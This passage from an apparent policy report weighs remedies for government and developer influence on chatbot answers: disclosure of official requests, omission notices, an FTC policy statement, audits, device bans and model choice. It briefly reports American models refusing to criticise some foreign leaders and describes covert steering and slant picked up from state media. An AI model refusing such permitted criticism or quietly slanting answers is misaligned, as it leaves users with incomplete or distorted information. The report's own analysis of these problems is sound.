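| A choice of several models | Dependence on one developer | Slant that the models share |

The Oversight Board wants AI companies to disclose and explain how they respond to government requests that affect a model's output, at any stage from training to release. It also wants them to publish policies for demands that conflict with human-rights law (Calvert, 2026, in *Chilling Political Dissent*). The Board could not determine why American models refuse to criticise some foreign leaders, and such disclosures could help explain it. If a company reported no requests, researchers could focus more on training text and the developer's own caution as possible causes. Disclosure would work less well for Chinese developers, which are unlikely to be free to publish their regulator's demands.

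Notices that flag omissions would help readers. OpenAI already promises them for local versions of ChatGPT, and a law could require every developer to provide them. Notices might also weaken the effect of a slanted answer, since Velez and colleagues cite research in which people found a chatbot less persuasive when they perceived it as biased. But a developer can't flag an omission it doesn't know about, such as one the model picked up from state newspapers.

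Enforcing a notice rule requires determining only whether a law or an official demand changed the answer. In July 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission proposed a broader policy statement against developers that "surreptitiously" train models to distort factual answers for ideological reasons. To enforce it, the commission would have to decide what counts as an undistorted answer, which would give the government some of the influence over answers that the policy is supposed to keep from companies. Calvert also notes that all but one of the commission's examples are hypothetical.

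Audits can catch covert steering because, as Velez and colleagues argue, it has to show up in what the chatbot writes. Auditors would need to repeat their questions after each update and in each language, and they can miss an omission if they don't know the subject. They would also need to test domestic products, which the American action plan's call for evaluations of Chinese models does not cover.

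A ban on officials' devices fits the reasons most Western governments gave for restricting DeepSeek. It keeps official documents off the company's servers without restricting the public. A government worried about its citizens' beliefs would need other measures as well.

If several models are available, users who notice a slant in one can switch to another, and the Human Rights Committee strongly supports media pluralism. But few people compare chatbots on political questions, and many keep the one that came with their phone. Switching also achieves little if every model was trained on the same state media or follows the same law. People in China, for example, can choose among many licensed chatbots, but all must follow the same content rules.
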